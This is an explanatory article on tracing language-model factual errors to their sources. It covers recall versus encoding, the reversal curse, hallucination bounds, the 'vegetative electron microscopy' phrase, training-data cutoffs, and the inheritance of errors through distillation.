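The "recall failure" profile covers only facts that the model does not recover even with thinking. In the broader sense, a recall failure is any wrong answer about a fact that the model has encoded, so the Ines Farrow fact produces recall failures even though its profile is "recall with thinking".

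GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models had encoded 95–98% of the facts, but without thinking they could not recall 25–33% (the paper also gives this range as 26–34%). In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that were encoded but could not be recalled without it. For GPT-5, thinking recovered 21.5 of 33.7 percentage points, or 64%.

Whether an error more likely reflects a missing fact or a failure of recall therefore depends on the model. Among the facts that GPT-5 got wrong even with thinking, encoded facts outnumbered unencoded ones by about three to one. For Gemma 3 1B, a very small model, unencoded facts outnumbered encoded ones by more than six to one.

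Obscurity affected recall more than storage. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of facts from the most visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 94.5% from the least visited fifth. It could directly recall 84.6% of the encoded facts from the most visited pages, but only 63.3% of those from the least visited.

Calderon and colleagues found that rewording the questions made no significant difference in any of 104 statistical tests. They compared plain questions with other plain questions, not with misleading ones, so this result does not necessarily conflict with the errors that Simhi and colleagues produced by altering prompts. They also compared overall success rates, which could stay the same even if a rewording made some facts easier to recall and others harder.

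Thinking might help by making answers more varied, by letting the model infer the fact, or by helping it recall the fact. Calderon and colleagues favour recall. Models trained to think became more consistently right, which greater variety would not explain, and thinking recovered only 5–20% of the facts the models had not encoded, which suggests that inference plays a small part. Thinking can also introduce mistakes. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) found that a model is more likely to get the final answer wrong if it invents a fact while reasoning. A wrong answer given after thinking may therefore come from an invented step rather than from the training data, so an investigator should keep the reasoning text if it is available.

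### Does a correct answer in context prove storage?

The prompts for testing encoding include a median of 100 words of context, which might let a model guess the answer. To prevent this, Calderon and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro reject facts that were easy to guess or had several possible answers, which left only 36% of the candidates. But their instructions to Gemini include a lenient example of a suitable test, in which the model must name the chart, *Hot Country Songs*, that a country singer's singles "have charted on". A model that had never heard of the singer could guess that. The researchers kept their worked examples out of the benchmark, but similar facts may have got in.

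Some guessing would not overturn the main result. If a model has stored a share *s* of the facts and can guess a share *r* of the rest from context, its apparent encoding rate is

*s* + (1 − *s*) × *r*

Suppose a model appears to have stored 95% of the facts, but it can guess half of those it has not stored. It would still have stored 90%, and the other five percentage points would be correct guesses. If the model missed any of these guessed facts in the ordinary questions, they would be wrongly counted as failures of recall.

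Gemma 3 1B appeared to have encoded only 14% of the facts, so it could not have guessed more than 14% of those it had not stored. Larger models probably guess better. To measure how much better, researchers could run the same test on articles about events that happened after a model's training ended.

The scoring rule has a larger effect. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes either of two prompts, but as known only if it answers all four questions correctly. If a model had an independent 90% chance of passing each prompt or question, it would pass at least one of the two prompts 99% of the time and all four questions only 66% of the time (0.9⁴). A third of the facts would then appear stored but not recalled, even though the questions were no harder than the encoding prompts. Real results are not independent, so the actual distortion is probably smaller. Counting only the two direct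 questions reduces it further, and GPT-5 still failed at least one of them for 17% of the facts it had encoded. So the recall failures are real, but the overall figure of about a third exaggerates how often a model would fail a single plain question about a fact it has stored.

The benchmark also takes its facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles, which developers are likely to include in training data and other websites often copy. An encoding rate of 95–98% is therefore little evidence that models encode facts about minor characters in *The Salt Clerk*. A model that had learned about the lighthouse from a local history might also fail to complete Wikipedia's sentence and appear not to have encoded the fact, because "not encoded" means only that two particular prompts failed to elicit it.

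The right context for the landlady's name is a passage from the novel that leads up to "Oda" without mentioning the name earlier, since the model could otherwise copy it. Calderon and colleagues put the cost of fully profiling a leading model at about $500, so testing a few dozen facts from one book should be affordable.

### The order in which a text states a fact

Asking about a fact in reverse can show how the training text stated it. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3 on facts about celebrities they had invented, so the facts could not have been in its earlier training data. They wrote 30 facts with the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and 30 with the description first. Each fact had 30 paraphrases that kept the same order. They then asked the model about the facts in both directions.

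| Order in the training text | Correct when the question keeps that order | Correct when the question reverses it |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

A model given the description of a celebrity from the name-first group assigned the right name no higher probability than a random one. Models could match the description to the name when the prompt itself contained the fact.

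The effect was weaker for real facts. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time. Given the parents it had named correctly, it could name the celebrity child only 33% of the time. For instance, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but not Tom Cruise as her son. The researchers suggest that the celebrity's name more often comes first in the training data, though they could not check this. Influence functions, which estimate how much each training document affects an output, also point to an effect of word order.

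Berglund and colleagues concluded that a model trained on "A is B" does not learn "B is A". This could happen because the model does not understand how the two statements are related, or because it can recall the fact only in the order it learned. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) separated these explanations in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* by training small models from scratch on text about invented families.

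For some families, the text stated each relationship both ways, which let the models learn that "father" and "son" are inverses. For the test families, the text said only "A is the father of B". The models answered "Who is the son of A?" with a peak accuracy above 95%, although the text never said that B was A's son. Answering requires understanding the word "son", but A still comes before B. Accuracy peaked at only about 50% on questions like "Who is the father of B?", which use the original word but put B first.

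The models had therefore learned the relationship, but their answers depended on the order. When the training text stated people's jobs in both orders, the difference almost disappeared. It was also nearly absent in a diffusion model, which does not generate text from left to right. However, the evidence comes from simple template sentences about a few kinds of relationship, and Zhu and colleagues did not test reversals in a model trained on ordinary text. *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (2025) proposes a different cause, that models represent a person inconsistently when the person is the subject of one sentence and the answer to predict in another.

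Calderon and colleagues found a smaller gap in GPT-5, which knew 82.9% of its encoded facts in the direct order and 74% in reverse. The web probably states many of these facts both ways, unlike the invented facts in the original experiment. The gap disappeared in multiple choice, where reverse questions were easier than direct ones for nine of the 13 models and about equally hard for the other four. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models store the connection in both directions but have trouble recalling it in reverse.

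Earlier experiments in *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (Lin, Fu and colleagues, 2024) suggest another explanation for the multiple-choice result. The researchers trained six models on the same kind of invented facts and asked them to match descriptions to names.

| Order in the training text | Names the person without options | Picks the person from four options |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 0.3–3.9% | 65–78% |
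| Description first | 85–94% | 22–31% |

The options supply the names, so a model only has to recall the description that goes with each name and check whether it fits. Models that learned the description first did no better than guessing when they had options, even though they could answer without them. When Lin and colleagues asked four of the models to write down a relevant fact before choosing, the models usually began with a name from the options, which didn't help if they had learned the facts with the description first.

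The multiple-choice result therefore shows that the models had stored the facts, though not necessarily in both directions. Thinking reduced GPT-5's gap from 9 percentage points to 2, but it may have worked in the same way, with the model generating possible names and checking each one. Either way, the original interpretation was too strong. A model that fails a reverse question may still have learned the fact, and the failure is better evidence about the order in which the training text presented the fact than about whether the fact is missing.

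This could help an investigator choose between sources. Suppose *The Salt Clerk* contains the sentence "Oda kept the boarding house on Quay Street", while the only review to mention it has "the boarding house on Quay Street belonged to Oda". If the model can answer "What did Oda keep?" but not "Who kept the boarding house on Quay Street?", the result fits the novel, and the opposite result would fit the review. The method works only if each source consistently uses one order, and a novel usually mentions its characters in many ways. Names are also easier to score than descriptions, which partly explains the difference between 96.7% and 50% in the GPT-3 experiment. The investigator should therefore compare the result with those for similar facts whose order in the training text is known.

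### Facts that appeared once or never

If a fact is absent from the training data and a model cannot work it out, the model's answer is a guess. Kalai and colleagues derived a lower limit for such errors that depends on the singleton rate, which is the number of facts that appear exactly once divided by the total number of statements in the training data. Suppose the data states birthdays ten times: Einstein's six times, a footballer's twice, and two other people's once each. The singleton rate is 2/10, or 20%.

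Alan Turing's work on missing observations explains why this number is useful. The share of observations that have occurred only once is a good estimate of the chance that the next one will be new. If users ask about birthdays in the same proportions as the training text mentions them, about 20% of their questions will be about people whose birthdays the model never saw. In simplified notation, the full limit is

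error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/*m* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

Here *m* is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to a question, *N* is the number of training statements, and *δ* measures how poorly the model's probabilities match the actual frequencies. For birthdays, *m* is 364. With a billion statements, a singleton rate of 20% and a *δ* of zero, the model should be wrong at least 19% of the time. With only a million statements, this minimum falls to about 8%.

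The theorem's unavoidable errors concern facts the model never saw. The singletons, facts it saw once, are used only to estimate how many unseen facts there are. The theorem does not imply that a model forgets the singletons. How well a model retains a fact after one mention is a separate question, and the answer depends partly on the model's size.

*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) reports simulations in which the error rate followed the singleton rate as the theory predicts. In some of them, giving extra weight to about 6% of the training examples halved the errors by making the model's probabilities less accurate, so *δ* can greatly affect the error rate. An earlier version of the theory, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), warns that the limit may not hold when one document contains several facts. A novel contains hundreds and usually repeats its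 characters' names, so we can't use this formula to calculate an error rate for *The Salt Clerk*.

The theory covers only arbitrary facts. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) contrasts these with systematic facts, which follow from rules. A model can't work out a stranger's birthday, but it can work out the day of the week for a date it has never seen, and a mistake there would probably be a calculation error.

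Models' guesses about arbitrary facts tend to have the right form but the wrong content. When Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's dissertation, each gave a different plausible computer science title and a different year, and none got both right. GPT-4's probabilities matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning but less closely afterwards, so a post-trained chatbot may repeat one guess far more often than its original uncertainty would justify.

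The model may still have stored the landlady's name even if its answers vary. The table shows how several prompts together could help distinguish the possibilities. Its entries are predictions, not experimental results.

| What the model has stored | Plain question, asked many times | Passage from the novel leading up to the name | Passage from the blog post leading up to the name |
|---|---|---|---|
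| No name | Various plausible names, or one common name | The same | The same |
| "Oda", from the novel | "Oda", or wrong names if recall fails | Mostly "Oda" | "Oda", or wrong names if recall fails |
| "Marta", from the blog post | Mostly "Marta" | "Marta", or various names | Mostly "Marta" |
| Both names | Either name, possibly "Marta" every time | Mostly "Oda" | Mostly "Marta" |

If the model has stored both names, an investigator who asks only the plain question might get "Marta" every time and conclude that the model had trained on the blog post but not on the novel. Prompting the model with the passage from the novel could show that it had trained on both.

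## Tracing a mistake to a corpus, edition or date

Some of the mistakes a model repeats were already in its training text. An investigator who knows where and when such a mistake arose may be able to tell which corpus (collection of text) or which edition of a work the model trained on, or how recent the text was. The best-known attempt to do this concerns the meaningless phrase "vegetative electron microscopy".

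### The history of a nonsense phrase

In the 1950s the journal *Bacteriological Reviews* printed its papers in two columns. When software later digitised two of these papers, it read straight across the columns and joined "vegetative" on the left to "electron microscopy" on the right, creating a phrase that no author had written.

The phrase then appeared in the English abstracts and captions of two Iranian papers, from 2017 and 2019. *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025) attributes this to a separate translation error. The Farsi word for "vegetative" differs by a single dot from the word for "scanning", as in scanning electron microscopy, a standard laboratory technique.

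Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds* (2025) describes what happened next. In November 2022 a Russian chemist pointed out the phrase in a paper on wastewater. Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who investigates scientific fraud, then found it in several more papers, most with authors from Iran. Springer Nature retracted the wastewater paper in 2024, citing several problems. MDPI changed the phrase in one of its papers to "scanning electron microscopy". Elsevier at first defended the wording as short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures", but later issued a correction. By April 2025, Google Scholar listed 22 papers containing the phrase.

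Magazinov suspected that a language model had learned the phrase from a bad scan of a 1959 paper, and that fraudsters had then copied the model's output. Snoswell and colleagues tested which models had learned it by giving them snippets of the 1950s papers and checking whether they continued with the nonsense phrase or something sensible. GPT-3 consistently produced the phrase, while the earlier models GPT-2 and BERT did not. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 also produced it. In one test of a GPT-3.5 model, the 17 most likely completions all contained it.

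The researchers compared what they knew about the models' training data and identified Common Crawl as the most likely source. Common Crawl is a nonprofit archive of public web pages that takes a new snapshot about once a month and goes back to 2008, according to Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*

### How strongly the phrase points to one corpus

The tests are good evidence that GPT-3 trained on the misread text. In the 1959 paper, "vegetative" comes before "cell wall", so a model that follows it with "electron microscopy" instead is unlikely to be guessing from the meaning of the passage.

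The evidence for Common Crawl is weaker, because GPT-3 differs from GPT-2 in other ways. It is more than 100 times as large, and larger models memorise more rare text, so GPT-2 may have trained on the phrase without memorising it. The phrase could also have come from the book collections that OpenAI used for GPT-3. The researchers inferred the source from descriptions of the datasets, and Freethink's *AI thinks “vegetative electron microscopy” is real* points out that they could do so only because OpenAI had named Common Crawl in its paper on GPT-3. A direct check would require finding the misread page in the snapshots that OpenAI used, but Common Crawl holds millions of gigabytes, too much for most researchers to search.

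Even if the researchers are right, the phrase does little to distinguish one developer's data from another's. *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data* (Baack, 2024) describes Common Crawl as a basic building block of language models. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 may share the phrase because both trained on the web. They could also have learned it from the newer papers. Since early 2025, news coverage has repeated the phrase so often that a new model could learn it without training on the scan, so it has lost much of its value as evidence, as the invented hamlet of Agloe did.

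When developers publish their training data, others can check it directly. *OLMoTrace* (2025) presents a tool that matches the output of OLMo models, word for word, against their full training data. If an OLMo model completed the phrase, the tool could show which documents contain it.

AI may not have put the phrase into the papers. Those from 2017 and 2019 came out before GPT-3 existed. In a follow-up, *Was nonsense ‘vegetative electron microscopy’ phrase a Farsi typo?* (2025), Retraction Watch reported that the translation error might explain the phrase better than AI does. The high share of Iranian authors fits this explanation, and so does MDPI's correction to "scanning". Snoswell and colleagues suggest that AI contributed to the increase in the 2020s, but they prompted the models with text from the 1950s papers, which is the text most likely to produce the phrase. A more relevant test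 would be to ask the models to write about electron microscopy in a new paper, or to translate a correct Farsi description of it. If they rarely produced the phrase, the translation error would be the better explanation for most of the papers.

### Which errors survive training

A mistake in the training data is useful for tracing only if the model repeats it. Kalai and colleagues note that pretrained models can reproduce factual errors from their data, and that post-training reduces some of them, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Obscure errors are therefore more useful for tracing than famous ones, because developers are less likely to have trained the model not to repeat them.

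Whether the errors in the training text are consistent also matters. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems, mixing correct and wrong solutions in equal numbers. The errors were random in some training sets and coherent in others. In the coherent sets, one false rule produced all the wrong solutions to a given type of problem. If the rule were "add 1 to every product", every wrong solution to 7 × 8 would give 57, whereas random errors might give 54 for that problem and be off by a different amount on the next.

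Krestnikov used two measures of whether the models favoured the correct solutions. Pair accuracy is the percentage of comparisons in which the model gives the correct solution a higher average probability per token than one wrong solution. The aggregate share compares the correct solution with all the possible wrong ones together:

aggregate share = *P*(correct) ÷ [*P*(correct) + sum of *P*(each possible wrong solution)]

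Comparing the correct solution with each wrong one can give a different picture from measuring the correct solution's total share of the probability. Suppose a model has no preference for the truth and reproduces the frequencies in its training data, where half the solutions are correct. If the other half all follow one false rule, the model gives 50% to the correct solution and 50% to the wrong one, so neither reliably wins. If they are split evenly among ten false rules that all give different results, the correct solution still gets 50%, but each wrong one gets only 5%. The correct solution then wins every comparison, although the model is no more likely to produce it than before.

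Krestnikov's experiment with several false rules, using a model with 3.5 million parameters, produced this pattern.

| Number of false rules | Pair accuracy | Aggregate share of the correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.0% | 47.9% |
| 2 | 79.1% | 47.8% |
| 3 | 83.1% | 41.8% |
| 5 | 86.1% | 41.9% |
| 10 | 90.1% | 38.7% |

In the first version of the paper, Krestnikov treated the jump in pair accuracy as evidence that models filter out errors that follow no single rule, but later withdrew that claim. The drop in the aggregate share does not show a growing preference for wrong solutions either. A model this small assigns some probability to solutions it never saw, so the total for wrong solutions rises as more of them are included in the sum.

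The most important figure for tracing is the probability of one particular wrong answer. With one false rule, the wrong solution had about 52% of the probability. With ten, the wrong solutions together had about 61%, but there were 8.5 of them per problem on average, so each would have only about 7% if they shared it evenly. In the ten-rule case, an investigator who checked only the model's most likely answer would usually see the correct one and might conclude that the false rules had not affected the model. Sampling many answers would reveal many errors, but few would recur often enough to count as characteristic mistakes.

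Larger models filtered out random errors to some extent. In models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, the correct solution's share was 54.5–56.8% when the errors were random and 49.3–50.7% when one rule produced them all. One coherent rule, which changed only the first multiplication in each problem, was an exception. With that rule, the correct solution's share was 55.6% in a model with 86 million parameters. Krestnikov has no explanation for this. Frequency also had a strong effect. When a false rule produced 80% of the training solutions, the model preferred the false solution in 90% of comparisons.

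Krestnikov found a similar result with Wikipedia paragraphs. Half the training text was unaltered, and a program had consistently replaced names in the other half, for example changing every "France" to "Japan". The models preferred the original version of new paragraphs 46–49% of the time, no better than chance. These models were small, and Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial ones.

If the results carry over, an error that is identical in every copy should be a better tracer than errors that vary. "Vegetative electron microscopy" is identical in every copy of the bad scan. Suppose one edition of *The Salt Clerk* spells the harbour "Hallen" throughout, while pirated scans of another edition each contain different misprints. A model would be more likely to repeat "Hallen" than any one misprint. Repeating "Hallen" would also be better evidence of an edition than the small differences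 in Llama 2's versions of *The Great Gatsby*, which could also come from the model's general knowledge of English. But "Hallen" must be rare elsewhere, and the edition must supply enough of the copies to compete with the usual spelling.

### Finding the version a model learned

A Wikipedia page changes over time, so its past versions are like a series of dated editions. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, use these versions to estimate a model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia, which is the date of the version that best matches what the model learned. It can be much earlier than the cutoff date that the developer reports. The method has five steps:

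1. Collect the version of each page that was current in each month. The researchers used 5,000 heavily edited pages, from April 2016 to April 2023.
2. Measure the model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens of every version.
3. For each month, discard the highest and lowest 2.5% of the results and average the rest.
4. Rescale the monthly averages so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1.
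5. Take the month with the lowest value as the effective cutoff. If the low point is broad, treat the result as a range of dates.

The invented example below uses three pages and four months. With so few pages, it skips the trimming in step 3.

| | January | February | March | April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page on a football club | 10.0 | 9.6 | 9.1 | 9.7 |
| Page on a city | 14.2 | 13.8 | 13.4 | 13.8 |
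| Page on a singer | 13.0 | 12.6 | 12.3 | 12.8 |
| Average perplexity | 12.4 | 12.0 | 11.6 | 12.1 |
| Rescaled value | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.63 |

The rescaled value for February is (12.0 − 11.6) ÷ (12.4 − 11.6) = 0.5. The effective cutoff is March. The April versions contain new sentences that the model predicts less well, and the January versions still have wording that editors had replaced by March.

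In practice, the effective cutoff was often years before the date of the Wikipedia copy that the developer had deliberately included.

| Model | Wikipedia copy the developer included | Lowest perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | March 2020, repeated three times | Around March 2020 |
| RedPajama | March 2023 | Mid-2019 |
| FalconRW | None: the developer excluded Wikipedia's own site | Around January 2020 |

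To explain the gaps, Cheng and colleagues searched nearly 4 trillion tokens of training data for text resembling the Wikipedia pages. They counted a document as a copy if it differed from some version of the page by less than 20%, and assigned it to the month of the closest version. More than 80% of the copies in RedPajama's data matched versions from before 2023. Other websites republish Wikipedia pages and leave them unchanged for years, so a web crawl from 2023 contains versions dating back to 2016. FalconRW's data contained such copies even though its developer had excluded Wikipedia itself.

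Deduplication programs miss many copies that differ only in spacing or citation numbers, so old copies of a page can outnumber the current one. In the invented example, if the training data held five copies of each January version and only one of each March version, the lowest perplexity would probably move to January. Removing duplicates can even make the effective cutoff earlier. When Pythia's developers removed the deliberate repeats of the March 2020 copy, the sharp low point disappeared and the cutoff moved back because older copies from the web then had more influence.

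The method needs the model's probabilities, but not many documents. It gave about the same dates with 100 pages as with 5,000, but less consistent results with 50. An investigator could adapt it to a novel by measuring perplexity only on the passages that differ between editions. The result would show which edition the model predicts best, but it wouldn't rule out training on other editions.

### What an outdated answer shows

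A model that names a mayor who left office years ago may still have been trained on data from after the change. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) shows why such a mistake is an unsafe guide to when the training data ended. The paper estimates what year a model treats as the present in two ways. One gives the model prompts such as "In 2019 there" and checks whether it favours "was" and "were" or present and future forms such as "is" and "will". The estimate is the first year for which the present and future forms are more likely. The other asks the model directly what year it is.

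For a model called OLMo 2 1B, different tests and different post-training gave dates more than two centuries apart.

| What the researchers examined | Date |
|---|---|
| End of the pretraining data | December 2023 |
| Best-predicted version of Wikipedia | October 2018 |
| Year implied by verb tense | 2023 |
| Year stated before post-training | 2011 on average, varying widely between prompts |
| Year stated after ordinary post-training | 2023 |
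| Year stated after post-training on examples without years | 2021 |
| Year stated after post-training with every year moved forward by 200 | 2223 |

The year that a chatbot states therefore depends heavily on its post-training, and the developer can also change it with an instruction. The researchers fine-tuned the model with the year in its instructions, then tested it with 351 different years given as the current one. It stated the given year 94.6% of the time, but its verb tense shifted to fit that year only 1.7% of the time.

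Verb tense gave better estimates of when the pretraining data ended. Across 13 models that had not undergone post-training, these estimates were off by 0.85 years on average, compared with 2.71 years for the *Dated Data* method. The comparison is not entirely fair, because Cheng and colleagues' method finds the version of Wikipedia that a model learned best, not the newest text in its training data. For Llama 3.1 8B, that version was from May 2019, although the pretraining data ran to December 2023. Such a model could easily give an outdated answer about something that Wikipedia covered differently in 2019.

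Suppose a town elected a new mayor in 2022, and a model names the old one. The probability of this answer might be 0.9 if the training data ended before the election. It might still be 0.5 if the data ran to 2024, because most pages about the town would be older than the election, and the model might have stored the new name without recalling it. The likelihood ratio is only 1.8, so an outdated answer does not show that the model lacks newer data. Naming the new mayor would be much stronger evidence, because the probability of that might be 0.4 if the data ran to 2024 and 0.01 if it ended before the election, a ratio of 40 in favour of the later date. A correct recent fact can therefore show that some of the training data is at least that new, as long as the model could not have guessed the fact or found it in the prompt or by searching the web.

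Asking about many facts that changed on known dates would be better than asking about one, but the result may still be unclear. Van Adrichem and colleagues tried to estimate the year from models' knowledge of particular events and of current facts, and neither test identified it clearly.

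## Was a mistake copied from another model?

A model can also learn a mistake from another model. Suppose two chatbots, A and B, both wrongly state that the real lighthouse in *The Salt Clerk* has 219 steps. B's developer may have trained it on A's answers, but the shared mistake has several other possible explanations.

| Explanation | Why the answers match | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation | B's developer trained it on A's answers | Compare B with an earlier version of itself |
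| Shared ancestry | B began as a copy of A, or both began as copies of an older model | Ask the older model the same question |
| Shared web data | Both developers used text that contains the mistake | Search for the mistake in text older than both models |
| Attractive wrong option | The option looks right to anyone who lacks the knowledge | Ask people and unrelated models, and repeat the question without options |
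| Faulty answer key | Both models are right and the key is wrong | Have an expert check the key |

These explanations can also combine. A might have learned the number from a web page and then passed it to B through distillation.

### How often models share wrong answers

Models from different developers often choose the same wrong option. Kim, Garg and colleagues measured this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), using two public leaderboards of multiple-choice results. They also estimated how much this agreement changes with developer, architecture (the model's basic design) and accuracy, holding the other factors constant.

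| | Helm | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Agreement if both models chose wrong options at random | 33% | 13% |
| Actual agreement when both were wrong | 60% | 42% |
| Change if they have the same developer | +2.2 points | +6.6 points |
| Change if they have the same architecture | Not estimated | +7.6 points |
| Change if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average | +13.5 points | +5.0 points |

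The chance rate is lower on Hugging Face because most of its questions have ten options. On Helm, having the same developer mattered much less than being accurate.

A single shared wrong option is therefore weak evidence of copying. If B repeated all of A's mistakes, the probability of a match would be 1, compared with 0.60 for a typical pair of models from different developers on Helm, so the likelihood ratio is at most 1/0.60, or about 1.7. For two accurate models, which would match about 74% of the time anyway, it is at most about 1.4. An open-ended answer such as 219 can be much stronger evidence, because unrelated models would rarely match on it unless they had learned it from the same source.

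Kim and colleagues conclude that models make more similar errors as they improve. They note that some wrong options may be closer to the truth, and that better models may choose those. Faulty answer keys could also make errors more similar, since a model that answers nearly every question correctly will mostly be marked wrong where the key is wrong. Preferences for certain answer letters may add to the agreement, though a permutation test can allow for them.

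Two models on Helm gave the same wrong answer far too often for these explanations to account for it. Google's Text Unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, were both wrong on about 22% of the questions, or roughly 3,100, and chose the same wrong option on all but about four of them. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two. The models may have a common ancestor, or the leaderboard may have recorded one model's answers under both names.

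Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) report even more agreement in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* They gave 15 models 305 questions with four options each, and the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. This figure may not be comparable with the one-in-three chance that two models guessing among the wrong options would match. If it is the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, two such models would average 67%, because they would score 100% when they matched and 50% when they did not.

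The hardest questions in the test show how models can miss the same questions without any copying. All 15 models missed five questions. On two of these the right answer was "both" or "none", but models tended to choose something more concrete. One required a document that the researchers had not supplied, one was ambiguous, and one depended on a disputed legal doctrine. Another question, which only one model got right, had an option that read "thirty percent (10%)".

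Manrique and colleagues also grouped the models by how often they chose the same option. Models of similar ability tended to group together more than models from the same developer. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 was closer to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro than to Claude Sonnet 4.5. But this measure counts shared correct answers, so any two accurate models will look alike, which makes it weak evidence about how ancestry affects errors.

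In *The Digital Afterlife of Empires*, Fukui (2026) favours shared web data as the explanation for errors that language models make about writing systems. Fukui asked models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and DeepSeek 3,000 yes-or-no questions about 300 scripts, and all four gave the same wrong answer to 172 of them. Wrong answers to a yes-or-no question always match, so the 172 should be compared with the number of questions all four models would get wrong by chance. Their error rates ranged from 18.5% to 25.5%. If their errors were independent, all four would be wrong on five or six questions (0.255 × 0.206 × 0.188 × 0.185 × 3,000 ≈ 5.5).

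Some of the excess shared errors may come from the answer key. About 75 of the 172 shared errors concern whether people used a script for religion, and Fukui accepts that informed researchers could disagree on this. Claude also helped to code the database that supplied the key. Without the religion questions, 97 shared errors remain, and the four models still tended to err in the same direction on the other nine features. Shared web data could explain this, but so could the models giving the same plausible answer when they have little information about a script.

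### Calculating how often two models will both be wrong

Multiplying error rates, as above, assumes that the errors are independent. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for two models whose errors are correlated:

probability that both are wrong = *p*₁*p*₂ + *r*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the models' error rates and *r* is the correlation between their errors. The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation.

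Suppose one model is wrong 10% of the time and the other 5%. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.5% of questions. If *r* is 0.3, the calculation is

0.10 × 0.05 + 0.3 × √(0.10 × 0.90 × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 0.005 + 0.020 = 0.025

Both models are now wrong on 2.5% of questions, five times as many as before. The overlap can reach at most 5%, when the weaker model misses every question that the stronger one misses. Then *r* is about 0.69 rather than 1, because the weaker model also misses questions that the stronger one gets right.

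Gorbett and colleagues apply the formula to true-or-false claims, where two wrong verdicts are always the same mistake. On a multiple-choice test, you have to multiply the result by the chance that the two models choose the same option when both are wrong. At Helm's average of 60%, the 2.5% becomes 1.5%, or 15 questions in a thousand. Finding 15 shared wrong answers between these two models would therefore be no reason to suspect copying.

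A correlation of 0.3 is realistic for models from different developers. Gorbett and colleagues studied 15 open models from five families, using simple classifiers called probes to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. The average correlation was 0.36 within a family and 0.26 between families. Two models from the same family both accepted the same false claim 9.8% of the time, compared with 8.9% for two models from different families. With another kind of probe, the rates were 8.4% within families and 8.9% between them. Being from the same family therefore has little effect on the number of errors two models share, and an investigator can't infer much from that number alone.

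The researchers also describe a way to confirm some shared errors without an answer key. They give each model two claims, exactly one of which must be true, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "larger". If both models accept both claims, they have made the same mistake. The check misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because those answers are consistent.

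### Which mistakes pass from teacher to student

Whether a student inherits its teacher's mistakes depends partly on the distillation method. In the simplest method, the developer trains the student on text that the teacher wrote. In a newer method, on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answers and the developer uses the teacher's predictions at each token to correct them. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested both methods in *ErrOPD* by planting errors in teachers.

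The task was to score eight items, such as products or customer reviews, and return a list with each item's identification code and score. The researchers trained teachers to end the list one item early, or to repeat a code, in about a fifth of their answers. The students almost never made these errors beforehand. The researchers then compared two training objectives for on-policy distillation, both based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. If *T* and *S* are the probabilities that the teacher and student give to a token, then, summing over all possible tokens,

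forward KL = Σ *T* ln(*T*/*S*)

reverse KL = Σ *S* ln(*S*/*T*)

Forward and reverse KL are both zero when the student matches the teacher exactly, but they move the student at different speeds. Reverse KL weights each token by the student's probability, so a token that the student almost never chooses has little effect on training. If the teacher ends the list early 20% of the time and the student 0.07%, the researchers' formulas give an initial push towards the error that is about 50 times weaker under reverse KL than under forward KL. The formulas correctly predicted which objective would pass on the error, but not how quickly.

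The table shows how far the students' error rates rose, in percentage points.

| Student and planted error | Teacher's error rate | Trained on the teacher's text | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B, short list | 19.4% | 19.8 | 13.4 | Under 0.05 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, short list | 21.8% | 19.2 | 19.6 | 0 |
| Olmo 3 7B, short list | 20.8% | 20.0 | 23.4 | 0 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, repeated code | 20.1% | 18.5 | 19.9 | 0 |

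Reverse KL delayed these errors but did not always prevent them. When the researchers trained for five times as long, three of eight Qwen3 students acquired the short-list error at about the teacher's rate, while the other five stayed near zero. Reverse KL also passed on the error within the normal training time if the student already made it in roughly 0.1–0.3% of its answers. Two students of the same teacher can therefore make different mistakes. A tester who looks only at a model's most likely answer can miss an inherited error. The Qwen3 students that had inherited the error rarely showed it until the researchers sampled their answers.

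Students did not copy a longer planted error exactly. Li and colleagues trained a teacher to replace the seventh item's code with a made-up string ten tokens long, which it did in 18.5% of its answers. After on-policy distillation, no student produced the string in 2,400 samples for each objective. Students trained with forward KL did learn to replace the real code, but they used other invented codes, which appeared in 12.3% of samples.

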